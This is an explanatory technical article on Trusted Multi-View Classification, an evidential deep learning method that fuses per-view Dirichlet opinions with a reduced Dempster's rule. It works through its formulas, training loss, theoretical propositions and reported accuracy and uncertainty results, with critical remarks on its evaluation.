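# Trusted Multi-View Classification and evidential uncertainty in multimodal classifiers

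## Views, Dirichlet distributions and belief masses

Trusted Multi-View Classification (TMC) is a machine-learning method that classifies items described by several sources of information. It also outputs a number that measures how little evidence supports each answer. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method with safety-critical uses such as computer-aided diagnosis and autonomous driving in mind. A separate neural network handles each source and outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. TMC then merges these outputs using a simplified version of Dempster's rule, a formula from 1960s statistics. Later researchers have changed the rule, questioned whether a network can learn a meaningful Dirichlet distribution, or turned to other models of uncertainty.

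### Combining views

A view is one source of information about a sample, such as a photograph, a caption, a depth map, or one type of feature extracted from an image. Researchers usually call views modalities when they differ in physical or data type. For example, a program that looks for lymphoma can use both a positron emission tomography (PET) scan, which highlights metabolic activity, and a computed tomography (CT) scan, which shows anatomy.

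Designers have to choose whether to combine views at the feature level or the decision level. Feature-level (early) fusion combines them inside one network. Denœux (2026), in *Evidential Machine Learning*, describes the usual strategy in medical imaging as concatenating the modalities and letting a deep network learn a joint representation. Denœux objects that concatenation assumes all modalities are equally useful and reliable everywhere. Decision-level (late) fusion gives each view its own classifier and combines their outputs with a formula such as an average. Early fusion can pick up patterns that appear only when the views are considered together, which late fusion generally cannot, but late fusion leaves a record of what each view contributed.

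One remedy is to learn a weight for each view. In a decision-level model for PET-CT lymphoma images, Denœux reports a learned reliability of 0.996 for PET and 0.975 for CT on lymphoma tissue, and 0.999 for PET and 0.863 for CT on background tissue. These coefficients differ by class but are the same for every patient. Han and colleagues think this stability is the weak point of most multi-view methods, because the quality of a view often changes from one sample to the next. A magnetic resonance image may be enough to diagnose one person, while another needs a PET scan. A sensor may work for most of a drive and then fail. Fixed weights cannot reflect such changes, so the model has to estimate each view's quality from the input for each sample.

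In TMC, as in decision-level fusion, every view has its own network. Han and colleagues describe the method as fusing at an "evidence level" because each network passes on the amount of support for each class in its view. These amounts determine both a prediction and a measure of uncertainty.

### Why softmax confidence seemed insufficient

An ordinary classifier's last layer computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. These probabilities look like a measure of confidence, with 0.95 for "cat" suggesting near-certainty.

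That reading calls for caution because adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. Scores of (1, 1, 1) and (9, 9, 9) both give one third per class, so any information in their overall level is lost. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, also object that the exponential inflates the probability of the leading class and that standard training yields a point estimate with no variance.

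They illustrate the problem by rotating a handwritten digit 1 step by step and classifying it with LeNet, an early image-recognition network. LeNet is correct at small angles, but it classifies the digit as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with quite high probability in both ranges. A network trained with their own method lowered its class probabilities and raised its uncertainty after roughly 50 degrees. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, gives a more recent example from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that its compilers filtered to fool classifiers. A standard network misclassified two of them with confidence of 86.9% and 94.95%, while Manchingal's uncertainty-aware model gave its own misclassifications 32.93% and 3.96%. These hand-picked examples show that softmax confidence can fail badly, but they do not establish how often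 it does.

A single probability also does not show how well founded it is. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, compares two events that an analyst might put at 0.5: heads on a fair coin, and life on a planet in some particular solar system. The estimate is well founded for the coin, but for the planet it only reflects a lack of knowledge. Jøsang therefore argues that an analyst needs a separate quantity for uncertainty about the probability itself.

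Machine-learning researchers usually express a related contrast as aleatoric versus epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or from overlap between classes, and more data does not reduce it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of noise, labelling errors, and the resemblance between some handwritten 0s and 6s. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and in principle more data reduces it. Manchingal illustrates the difference with roulette. Nobody can predict the next spin of a wheel even when the odds are known, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A player choosing among several wheels without knowing how each one works faces epistemic uncertainty as well. A classifier faces aleatoric uncertainty when an input lies where two classes overlap, and epistemic uncertainty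 when an input is far from anything in the training data.

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less clear in practice. Manchingal notes that more data is guaranteed to remove epistemic uncertainty only in the limit of infinite data, and only if the data cover the input space and the model is flexible enough. Some recent work also questions whether the two kinds separate cleanly in large networks. Most claims about TMC and related methods still rely on the distinction, because these methods are meant specifically to detect missing knowledge.

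### From evidence to an opinion

The alternative to softmax begins with evidence: one non-negative number eₖ for each class k, which states how strongly the input supports that class. With K classes, evidence determines a Dirichlet distribution, whose density at a vector of class probabilities p = (p₁, …, p_K) is

D(p | α) = (1 / B(α)) · p₁^(α₁ − 1) · p₂^(α₂ − 1) · … · p_K^(α_K − 1).

Here B(α) is a normalising constant, and the K concentration parameters α₁, …, α_K control the shape of the distribution. For three classes, the possible probability vectors fill a triangle, and each corner represents certainty in one class. The Dirichlet distribution spreads its density over that triangle, whereas a softmax output is a single point in it. Sensoy and colleagues call the distribution a "factory" of such points.

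When every parameter equals 1, the density is flat and all probability vectors are equally likely. Each observation that favours class k adds 1 to αₖ, and the density begins to pile up towards that corner. Evidence thus acts as a count of observations on top of a flat starting point. The remaining quantities follow directly:

αₖ = eₖ + 1  
S = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K  
bₖ = eₖ / S  
u = K / S  
p̂ₖ = αₖ / S

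S is the Dirichlet strength, equal to the total evidence plus K. The belief mass bₖ is the share of belief assigned to class k. The vacuity u is the share not assigned to any class; it is 1 when there is no evidence and shrinks as evidence accumulates. The belief masses and vacuity sum to 1 and together form an opinion. The classifier bases its prediction on the mean class probability p̂ₖ = bₖ + u/K, which adds to each belief mass an equal share of the vacuity, divided among the K classes.

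Han and colleagues give three examples with K = 3, and the numbers are worth working through.

| Evidence | Strength S | Belief masses | Vacuity u | Mean class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 1, 1) | 45 | 0.889, 0.022, 0.022 | 0.067 | 0.911, 0.044, 0.044 |
| (0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001) | 3.0003 | about 0 each | about 1 | 0.333 each |
| (5, 5, 5) | 18 | 0.278 each | 0.167 | 0.333 each |

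With evidence of (40, 1, 1), the density forms a sharp peak near one corner of the triangle. The prediction is clear because there is plenty of evidence and nearly all of it supports the same class. When the evidence is close to zero, the density is almost flat, so the equal class probabilities reflect a lack of information.

The case of (5, 5, 5) causes the most confusion. Its mean class probabilities are the same as with no evidence, but its vacuity is only 0.167. The density peaks in the middle of the triangle, and the standard deviation of each class probability falls from about 0.24 under the flat distribution to about 0.11. Han and colleagues describe this case as one of "high uncertainty", while conceding that the overall uncertainty is lower than with near-zero evidence. Their description fits if uncertainty means indecision between the classes, but not if it means the vacuity given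 by their own formula. Raising the evidence to (500, 500, 500) would lower the vacuity to 0.002 without changing the mean class probabilities.

Vacuity depends on the total amount of evidence, while the mean probabilities also depend on how the evidence divides among the classes, so low vacuity does not imply a clear prediction. For example, after many tosses of a fair coin, vacuity is low but the next toss is still unpredictable. Gao and colleagues use the term "dissonance" for uncertainty that arises from conflicting information, and they warn that it does not correspond neatly to either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

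Vacuity also depends on the number of classes. Sensoy and colleagues give a ten-class example in which the belief mass is 0.8 for one class and zero for the others. The vacuity is then 0.2, the strength is 10/0.2 = 50, and the evidence is 50 × 0.8 = 40. Forty units of evidence thus leave three times as much vacuity as in the three-class example of (40, 1, 1). *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2022) considers an observer who has seen one of 100 classes 100 times and the others never. The formulas above give that class a mean probability of only about one half, a result the paper calls "highly counter-intuitive". With two classes, the same 100 observations give 0.99.

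This happens because every class starts with a Dirichlet parameter of 1. With 100 classes, the prior weight is therefore 100, as much as all the observed evidence. Jøsang and colleagues propose a prior weight that starts at K, so that the distribution is flat before any evidence arrives, and then drops quickly towards 2. In the 100-class example, this raises the mean probability to about 0.98. Standard evidential classifiers keep the weight at K, so a vacuity of 0.3 reflects much more evidence in a 100-class problem than in a 5-class problem.

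### Dempster's rule and subjective logic

Belief masses come from Dempster–Shafer theory. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, studied situations in which evidence determines only upper and lower bounds on a probability, and gave a rule for combining sources of information. Shafer (1976), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, reinterpreted the lower bounds as degrees of belief and built the theory on the combination rule. The computer scientist Jeff Barnett later gave the theory its name.

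Dempster–Shafer theory uses a mass function m to distribute a total mass of 1 over sets of classes, including single classes. The mass m(A) represents evidence only that the true class is somewhere in A. Mass on the full set of classes, Θ, represents ignorance, and the empty set always has mass zero. The belief in A is the total mass on sets contained in A, and the plausibility of A is the total mass on sets that overlap A. Belief and plausibility are lower and upper bounds on how far the evidence supports A.

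Dempster's rule combines two independent mass functions m₁ and m₂. It multiplies every mass in m₁ by every mass in m₂ and assigns each product to the intersection of the two sets. Some pairs of sets have no class in common, and the total of their products is the conflict κ. The rule discards κ and rescales the rest:

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = (1 / (1 − κ)) · Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), summing over all B and C with B ∩ C = A.

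Suppose the classes are cat, dog and bird. A blurry photograph assigns a mass of 0.7 to {cat, dog} and 0.3 to Θ. A sound recording assigns 0.5 to {dog}, 0.2 to {bird} and 0.3 to Θ. Only {cat, dog} and {bird} conflict, so κ = 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The combined mass on {dog} is (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.14) = 0.581. In the same way, {cat, dog} gets 0.244, {bird} gets 0.070 and Θ gets 0.105. Ignorance, the mass on Θ, has therefore fallen from 0.3 in each source to about 0.1. The belief in dog is 0.581 and its plausibility is 0.930.

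Dempster's rule requires the sources to be independent, which two views of the same object may not be. It also divides by 1 − κ, so it is undefined when the sources conflict completely, and Lotfi Zadeh's well-known objection concerns its behaviour when they nearly do. The full rule allows mass on any non-empty subset of the classes, and ten classes have 1,023 such subsets. TMC uses a reduced rule that allows mass only on single classes and on Θ, so ten classes need only 11 masses.

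A mass function restricted in this way has the same form as an opinion, with the belief masses on the single classes and the vacuity on Θ. The word "vacuity" echoes Dempster-Shafer theory, where a belief function with all its mass on Θ is called "vacuous" (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Dempster Shafer theory*). Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang of the University of Oslo first presented in 1997, connects opinions to Dirichlet distributions. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* uses "opinion" for the representation of a subjective belief. A full opinion in subjective logic also includes a base rate aₖ for each class, which is the probability of that class before any evidence arrives.

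When the vacuity is above zero, each opinion corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution, and vice versa. Gao and colleagues give the link as αₖ = bₖW/u + aₖW, where W is the prior weight. Evidential classifiers use the special case in which W = K and every class has the base rate aₖ = 1/K, which gives αₖ = eₖ + 1. TMC uses this correspondence twice, first to convert each view's Dirichlet distribution into masses for fusion, and then to convert the fused masses back into a Dirichlet distribution.

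The correspondence between Dirichlet parameters and belief masses does not show that any particular way of combining the masses is right. Subjective logic has several fusion operators. Jøsang lists Dempster's rule, under the name "belief constraint operator", alongside cumulative and averaging fusion.

### Evidential deep learning

Sensoy and colleagues brought these ideas into neural networks in 2018, and their method gave evidential deep learning (EDL) its name. They replace the softmax layer with a function that cannot output negative numbers, such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. They then treat the outputs as evidence and use the formulas above to calculate the class probabilities and the vacuity. This takes a single pass through the network, which Gao and colleagues present as the main attraction of EDL. The main alternatives, Bayesian neural networks and ensembles of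 networks, generally require repeated passes or extra parameters.

The difficult part is training, because the training data contain class labels and no record of how much evidence an input deserves. Sensoy and colleagues average the squared error over the whole Dirichlet distribution. For one sample, with yₖ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss is

Σₖ (yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ) / (S + 1).

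The squared difference pushes the mean probabilities towards the label. The other term, the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, shrinks as S grows, so producing more evidence lowers the loss where it also improves the fit.

This loss alone can leave evidence on the wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues describe a network that learns to treat a large circular stroke as evidence for the digit 0. If 6s with the same stroke are rare in the training set, reducing the evidence the stroke gives for 0 may raise the loss on the 0s more than it lowers the loss on the 6s, so the network may keep the misleading evidence. Sensoy and colleagues therefore add a penalty that measures how far the evidence for incorrect classes departs from the flat distribution, and they phase it in over the first ten training epochs. TMC uses a related loss with the same kind of penalty.

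*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists the intended results of this training as high evidence for the correct class, low evidence for all other classes, and high vacuity for unseen inputs. It also describes high uncertainty away from the training data as an intentional consequence of the flat prior and the penalty. However, the loss covers only training samples, so high vacuity on unfamiliar inputs depends on how the network generalises and has to be tested experimentally.

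### Measuring calibration and detection

Researchers often test a classifier's uncertainty estimates by checking its calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. For a Dirichlet classifier, the natural choice of confidence is the largest mean class probability.

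The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 0.9 confidence and 70 are correct. The gap is 0.20, and so is the ECE if there are no other predictions. Now suppose it also makes 300 predictions at 0.6 confidence, of which 180 are correct. That bin has no gap, so the overall ECE falls to 0.05, although the first group is as overconfident as before. The ECE can therefore be low even when a small set of predictions is badly overconfident. A low ECE also does not imply skill. With ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class 0.1 on every input is useless but has an ECE of about zero.

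The other test uses out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. In Manchingal's example, a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, is given images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The evaluator pools familiar and unfamiliar inputs and ranks them by an uncertainty score such as vacuity. For each threshold on that score, the evaluator calculates the share of unfamiliar inputs correctly flagged and the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. Plotting the first share against the second gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is called the AUROC.

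The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If three familiar inputs have vacuities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar inputs have 0.3 and 0.8, the unfamiliar input has the higher vacuity in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

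AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every vacuity would leave it unchanged. A model can therefore separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs well while its stated confidence is far from its accuracy, and the reverse can also happen. AUROC also depends heavily on the choice of test data. Manchingal notes that some researchers use OOD only for entirely new classes, while others include familiar classes in a new style or setting. A model's AUROC for telling house numbers from photographs of animals is thus weak evidence of how the model would handle a familiar animal photographed in fog.

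## The case for Trusted Multi-View Classification

Han and colleagues introduced TMC in a 2021 conference paper. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a theoretical analysis of the fusion rule, a stronger variant of the model and a wider set of experiments. Both papers replace fixed view weights with the evidence for each sample. Gao and colleagues credit TMC with bringing evidential deep learning into multi-view classification.

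### From each view to a joint opinion

Each view has its own network, either a small fully connected one for ready-made feature vectors or a large pretrained model for raw images or text. A non-negative activation function, such as ReLU or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), turns the network's K outputs into evidence, and TMC uses the formulas given earlier to compute an opinion from that evidence.

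TMC then has to merge the opinions. Han and colleagues work with opinions because, they argue, several Dirichlet distributions have no closed-form combination. This is too strong as a general claim, since multiplying two Dirichlet densities and rescaling gives another Dirichlet distribution whose evidence is the sum of the two. What they need is a rule that takes account of each view's vacuity, and Dempster's rule does so. For two views A and B, the reduced rule is

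bₖ = (bₖᴬ bₖᴮ + bₖᴬ uᴮ + bₖᴮ uᴬ) / (1 − C)  
u = uᴬ uᴮ / (1 − C)  
C = Σ bᵢᴬ bⱼᴮ, summing over all pairs of different classes i ≠ j.

Superscripts indicate the view. The fused belief in class k combines the cases where both views support k with those where one supports k and the other's mass is uncommitted. Fused vacuity comes only from uncommitted mass in both views. C is the conflict, written κ in the full rule. With more than two views, TMC applies the rule repeatedly.

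The last step converts the fused opinion back into a Dirichlet distribution by setting S = K/u, eₖ = bₖS and αₖ = eₖ + 1. The mean of this distribution gives the final class probabilities.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and bird, and a photograph gives strong evidence for cat while a short caption gives a little evidence for both cat and dog.

| | Evidence | Belief masses | Vacuity u | Mean class probabilities |
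|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | (14, 2, 1) | 0.700, 0.100, 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.750, 0.150, 0.100 |
| Caption | (1, 1, 0) | 0.200, 0.200, 0 | 0.600 | 0.400, 0.400, 0.200 |
| Fused | (19.67, 3.67, 1.00) | 0.720, 0.134, 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.756, 0.171, 0.073 |

The conflict here is 0.18. The photograph dominates the result, as Han and colleagues intend, because its vacuity is a quarter of the caption's.

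The fused evidence also has a shorter formula. In any opinion bₖ/u equals eₖ/K, so dividing the fused belief by the fused vacuity cancels the factor 1 − C and leaves

eₖ = eₖᴬ + eₖᴮ + eₖᴬ eₖᴮ / K.

For each class, reduced Dempster's rule thus sums the evidence from the two views and adds the product of the two amounts divided by the number of classes. In the example, the caption provides one unit of evidence each for cat and dog, but it raises the evidence for cat by 5.67 and for dog by only 1.67, because the product term is larger for the class the photograph favours. The conflict C cancels out of the formula, so disagreement between views affects the fused evidence only by making the product terms small or zero.

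A view with no evidence leaves the other view's evidence unchanged, which makes missing data easy to handle. *When do quantum views help?* (2026), a study that adds circuit-derived features to measured ones, uses TMC this way, assigning zero evidence to any missing view.

### The training loss

TMC averages a loss over the Dirichlet distribution, as Sensoy and colleagues do, but uses cross-entropy in place of squared error. Cross-entropy is −log pₖ for a sample whose true class is k. The mean of log pₖ under a Dirichlet distribution is ψ(αₖ) − ψ(S), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. With yₖ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, the averaged loss is

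Σₖ yₖ (ψ(S) − ψ(αₖ)).

When the parameters are whole numbers, the difference for the true class is the sum 1/αₖ + 1/(αₖ + 1) + … + 1/(S − 1). The sum shrinks as the true class takes a larger share of S. It also shrinks when S grows with the shares unchanged, so a network could lower its loss on an ambiguous input by raising the evidence for every class.

The same kind of penalty that Sensoy and colleagues use counteracts this. TMC first resets the true class's parameter to 1 and leaves the others alone, which gives a vector α̃. It then measures how far the resulting distribution departs from the flat one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical:

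KL = log[ Γ(Σₖ α̃ₖ) / (Γ(K) Πₖ Γ(α̃ₖ)) ] + Σₖ (α̃ₖ − 1)(ψ(α̃ₖ) − ψ(Σⱼ α̃ⱼ)).

The reset limits the penalty to evidence for wrong classes, so the penalty doesn't push down the evidence for the right one. The loss for one opinion is the averaged cross-entropy plus λ times this penalty. The table gives the values for three evidence vectors when the first of three classes is the true one and λ = 1.

| Evidence | Averaged cross-entropy | KL penalty | Total |
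|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 1, 1) | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 1.16 | 1.52 | 2.68 |

Averaged cross-entropy alone is lower for (5, 5, 5) than for no evidence, although both vectors give the true class a probability of one third. With the penalty added, zero evidence gives the lower loss when the network cannot classify an input. The penalty is also quite strict. In the first row, most of the loss comes from a single unit of evidence for each wrong class.

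Han and colleagues gradually raise λ, which scales the penalty, from 0 to 1 during training. If the penalty were at full strength from the start, it might push the network to near-flat distributions before other weights had been tried.

The journal version justifies this loss with a variational argument like the one behind the variational autoencoder, a network that infers hidden variables by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. Here the hidden variable is the vector of class probabilities. The bound combines the averaged log-likelihood, which gives the digamma expression, with a KL divergence between the network's Dirichlet distribution and a prior. The divergence in the bound includes the evidence for the true class, but the one in the loss leaves that evidence out and is rescaled by λ, so the final loss resembles the bound but is not itself a bound. The variational argument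 therefore motivates the form of the loss but does not show that the network learns the right amount of evidence.

TMC applies this loss to the fused opinion and to every single-view opinion, and adds the results:

total loss = loss(fused) + loss(view 1) + … + loss(view M).

The fusion formulas use only addition, multiplication and division, so gradients pass back through them and train all the view networks together. The single-view losses keep each network usable as a classifier on its own. Without them, a network that contributes little to the fused result would get little training toward a sensible opinion.

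### What the four propositions require

The journal version's theoretical analysis covers what happens when the rule adds an opinion B to an existing opinion A. Let t be the true class.

Proposition 3.1 concerns accuracy. If B assigns at least as much belief to the true class as A assigns to any class, then the fused belief in the true class is at least as high as A's. B must already support the true class strongly, so the proposition guarantees nothing when B is a mediocre or misleading view. Nobody can check this condition on B at prediction time, because the true class is unknown.

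The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example above, if the animal is a cat, the caption's belief of 0.2 is well below the photograph's 0.7, yet fusion still raises the belief in cat to 0.720. The conclusion is also weaker than a statement about accuracy, because it concerns only the belief in the true class, and another class may still have the highest belief. Suppose the animal is a cat, A gives dog 0.4 and cat 0, and B gives dog 0.5 and cat 0.4. The condition holds, and the belief in cat rises from 0 to 0.29, but the fused prediction is still dog, with a belief of 0.64. Han and colleagues claim only that an added opinion "can potentially improve the classification accuracy".

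Proposition 3.2 limits the damage from an unhelpful view. The fall in belief in the true class can be no larger than

bₜᴬ · (1 + uᴬ) / (1/(1 − uᴮ) + uᴬ).

If B has no evidence, so that uᴮ = 1, the limit is zero. For a confident view A with uᴬ = 0.1, fusion can remove at most about 11% of A's belief in the true class when uᴮ = 0.9, about 52% when uᴮ = 0.5, and about 91% when uᴮ = 0.1. The rule therefore protects a good view against a bad one only if the bad view has high vacuity, so a broken camera can still do a great deal of harm if its network outputs plenty of evidence.

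Proposition 3.3 states that fusion never raises vacuity above that of either view. This holds unconditionally because neither the added evidence nor the product term in the formula for fused evidence can be negative, so it applies even to a noisy view or one whose evidence is random. Han and colleagues present the reduction as an advantage, though it is in tension with their remark that u increases when views conflict, which is true only by comparison with equally confident views that agree.

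Under Proposition 3.4, the fused vacuity increases with the vacuity of each view, provided the proportion of evidence for each class stays fixed as the total changes. For example, two views with a vacuity of 0.9 each always combine to a vacuity between 0.81 and 0.82. Han and colleagues use the proposition to argue that two poorly informed views cannot together produce a confident prediction.

All four propositions take the opinions as given and describe what the rule does to them. Propositions 3.1 and 3.2 are useful only to the extent that the networks produce low evidence for bad inputs and high evidence for good ones, which has to be tested empirically.

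### Enhanced TMC and its pseudo-view

Han and colleagues concede that TMC, like late fusion in general, is weak on patterns that span several views, such as a shape visible in one view combined with a texture visible in another.

Enhanced TMC (ETMC) adds a pseudo-view to deal with this. In the simplest form, the model concatenates the features of all the views and feeds them to one more evidential network, which outputs its own opinion. The reduced rule then merges this opinion with the others, and the total loss gains a term for the pseudo-view. For models that start from raw images or text, the pseudo-view concatenates the outputs of the large pretrained networks, so the extra network is tiny. ETMC in effect combines early and late fusion, and designers can replace the concatenation with a more elaborate joint representation.

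Han and colleagues use Propositions 3.1 and 3.2 to argue that the extra opinion can help and is unlikely to do much harm. The argument does not cover the independence that Dempster's rule requires. A pseudo-view built from the other views is not independent of them, so fusing them counts some information twice.

### Accuracy on six feature datasets

In the largest set of experiments, each view is a vector of previously extracted features. Scene15 contains 4,485 photographs of 15 kinds of indoor and outdoor scene, with three feature types that describe overall layout, edge directions and local texture. HMDB contains 6,718 samples of 51 human actions, and PIE has 680 images of 68 people's faces. Handwritten has 2,000 digits with six feature types each, Caltech101 has 8,677 images of 101 kinds of object, and CUB pairs features from bird photographs with features from text descriptions. Han and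 colleagues set aside 20% of each dataset for testing and ran every method 30 times.

"Trusted Multi-View Classification" compares TMC with four methods that estimate uncertainty: Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off; deep ensembles, which train several networks; uncertainty-aware attention, which learns noisy weights on the input features; and the evidential classifier of Sensoy and colleagues (EDL). The table gives the mean accuracy, in percent, of TMC and the strongest baseline on each dataset.

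| Dataset | Best baseline, one view only | TMC | ETMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 98.30 (deep ensemble) | 98.51 | 98.75 |
| CUB | 90.19 (deep ensemble) | 91.00 | 91.04 |
| PIE | 84.36 (EDL) | 91.99 | 93.75 |
| Caltech101 | 92.37 (attention) | 92.93 | 92.83 |
| Scene15 | 52.96 (dropout) | 67.74 | 71.61 |
| HMDB | 59.88 (EDL) | 65.26 | 69.43 |

TMC beats every baseline on every dataset, with a gap of almost 15 points on Scene15, but the comparison favors it. The baselines were designed for a single view, so Han and colleagues gave each one only its best-performing view, while TMC used all of them (three feature types on Scene15). The results show that TMC benefits from having more views, but not how much of the benefit comes from the evidence and the fusion rule, because a plain average of three classifiers would also have helped.

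Han and colleagues gave the competitors all the views in two further experiments. In the first, they used canonical correlation analysis, a family of methods that project the views into a shared space where the views correlate as strongly as possible, and trained a linear classifier on the result. The best of these methods reached 55.77% on Scene15 and 54.34% on HMDB, well behind TMC. They are rather weak competitors, however, since on HMDB, EDL did better with one view than any of them did with two.

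In the second, they concatenated the features of all the views for the four uncertainty baselines and added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the test data. They added it to one view, or to three of the six views for Handwritten, where noise in a single view barely changes the result. The baselines lost accuracy sharply as the noise grew, while TMC and ETMC degraded much less. A network that takes in concatenated features has no means of ignoring a corrupted block of its input, whereas TMC can discount a whole view if its vacuity rises. Han and colleagues also treat the noisy samples as out-of-distribution inputs and report higher vacuity for them. On clean data, they describe their results only as "competitive". TMC's advantage over a baseline given the same information thus seems to be mainly robustness to corrupted views, and the large clean-data margins in the table probably owe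 much to the number of views.

### Depth maps, photographs and text

Han and colleagues also trained TMC directly on raw inputs. SUN RGB-D and NYU Depth V2 (NYUD2) pair colour photographs of rooms with depth maps that record how far away each point is, and the task is to name the type of room. TMC processed both views with ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection.

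On SUN RGB-D, with 19 room types and 4,659 test pairs, ETMC reached 61.3% and TMC 60.7%, against 59.5% for the best of seven earlier methods. On NYUD2, with 10 categories and 654 test pairs, ETMC reached 72.5%, but TMC's 70.0% was slightly below the 70.9% of the best earlier method. ETMC's 1.6-point margin on NYUD2 amounts to about ten images.

On SUN RGB-D, TMC reached 57.1% accuracy using only the colour photograph, while no earlier method in the comparison exceeded 50.6%. Adding depth raised TMC's accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with more than ten points (48.8% to 59.5%) for the earlier method with the best fused result. Much of TMC's lead therefore comes from better single-view networks. Han and colleagues attribute this to their total loss, which trains each view to classify on its own, though the training procedure may matter too. A TMC model still classifies photographs well if its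 depth sensor fails.

The fairest test of the fusion rule uses UMPC-FOOD101, a set of 86,796 web recipe pages, each with an image and text and labelled with one of 101 dishes. Every method used the same two pretrained networks, ResNet-152 for the images and BERT for the text, and Han and colleagues averaged five runs. They tested each baseline on its best view and on the concatenated outputs of the two networks. EDL reached 87.40% on its best view and 90.50% on the combined features. TMC reached 91.30% and ETMC 91.47%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points. EDL on the combined features uses the same information as TMC and ETMC and also outputs evidence, so comparing them isolates the effect of giving each view its own opinion and merging the opinions by rule. This improved accuracy by about one point, while adding the second view to EDL improved it by about three.

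### Setting uncertain samples aside

Besides accuracy, Han and colleagues want users to know which predictions to distrust. On SUN RGB-D, they treated a prediction as uncertain when its vacuity exceeded its largest belief mass. Removing the samples with uncertain predictions cut the error rate from 0.387 to 0.187.

Vacuity exceeds every belief mass exactly when every class has fewer than K units of evidence. Under this criterion, the model sets aside every SUN RGB-D image for which none of the 19 room types has at least 19 units of evidence.

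The improvement is large, but it reduces coverage. Reaching an error of 0.187 among the remaining images would require removing about a quarter of the test set even if every removed image had been misclassified. The real proportion must be higher, because some of the removed images would have been classified correctly. Han and colleagues observe that the proportion of uncertain images differs widely between room types, so a user who relied on this rule would get few predictions for some of them.

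Accuracy also rises as the permitted level of uncertainty falls, and correctly classified rooms have lower vacuity than misclassified ones. The uncertainty estimates are sensible on individual examples too. Among the five most uncertain food pages, one has unreadable symbols for text and others contain only website menus. The five least uncertain are all pages about macarons that name the dish in the text.

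These tests all concern ranking. Neither the conference paper nor the journal version reports the ECE or any other measure of calibration, even in the appendices, which is a notable omission for a method whose selling point is trust.

### Computing cost

Like other evidential classifiers, TMC needs only one forward pass. Han and colleagues measured computation in GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations per prediction, for models built on two ResNet-18 networks.

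| Model | GFLOPs | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| One view only | 1.82 | 11.19 |
| Late fusion by averaging | 3.64 | 22.37 |
| TMC | 3.64 | 22.37 |
| ETMC | 3.64 | 22.39 |
| TRecg, an earlier fusion network | 13.84 | 24.47 |

The fusion rule is a few lines of arithmetic on K + 1 numbers per view and adds negligible computation. The pseudo-view adds only about 20,000 parameters. By contrast, an ensemble of five late-fusion models would need 18.2 GFLOPs. Anyone who already runs one classifier per view can adopt TMC by changing the output layer, the loss and the averaging step, which probably explains much of its popularity as a starting point for later work.

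### How the accuracy results hold up in later reruns

Other researchers have since rerun both models as baselines on 14 datasets with five random seeds (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*). ETMC had higher mean accuracy than TMC on 13 of the 14, which supports the pseudo-view as a real but modest improvement. On Scene15, ETMC scored 78.1% and TMC 75.8%. On two larger collections of face and voice data, the gain was 2.1 points on YouTubeFace and almost nothing on MVoxCeleb.

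TMC's accuracy varies more between studies than these comparisons suggest. In *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) obtained 66.4% for TMC on Scene15, close to the original 67.7% but more than nine points below the figure from Zhang and colleagues. Both teams work at Xidian University and used the same three feature types, the same five seeds and an 80/20 split. Differences in training or preprocessing can evidently change TMC's accuracy by more than the gap between TMC and ETMC, so comparisons between methods are meaningful only within a single study.

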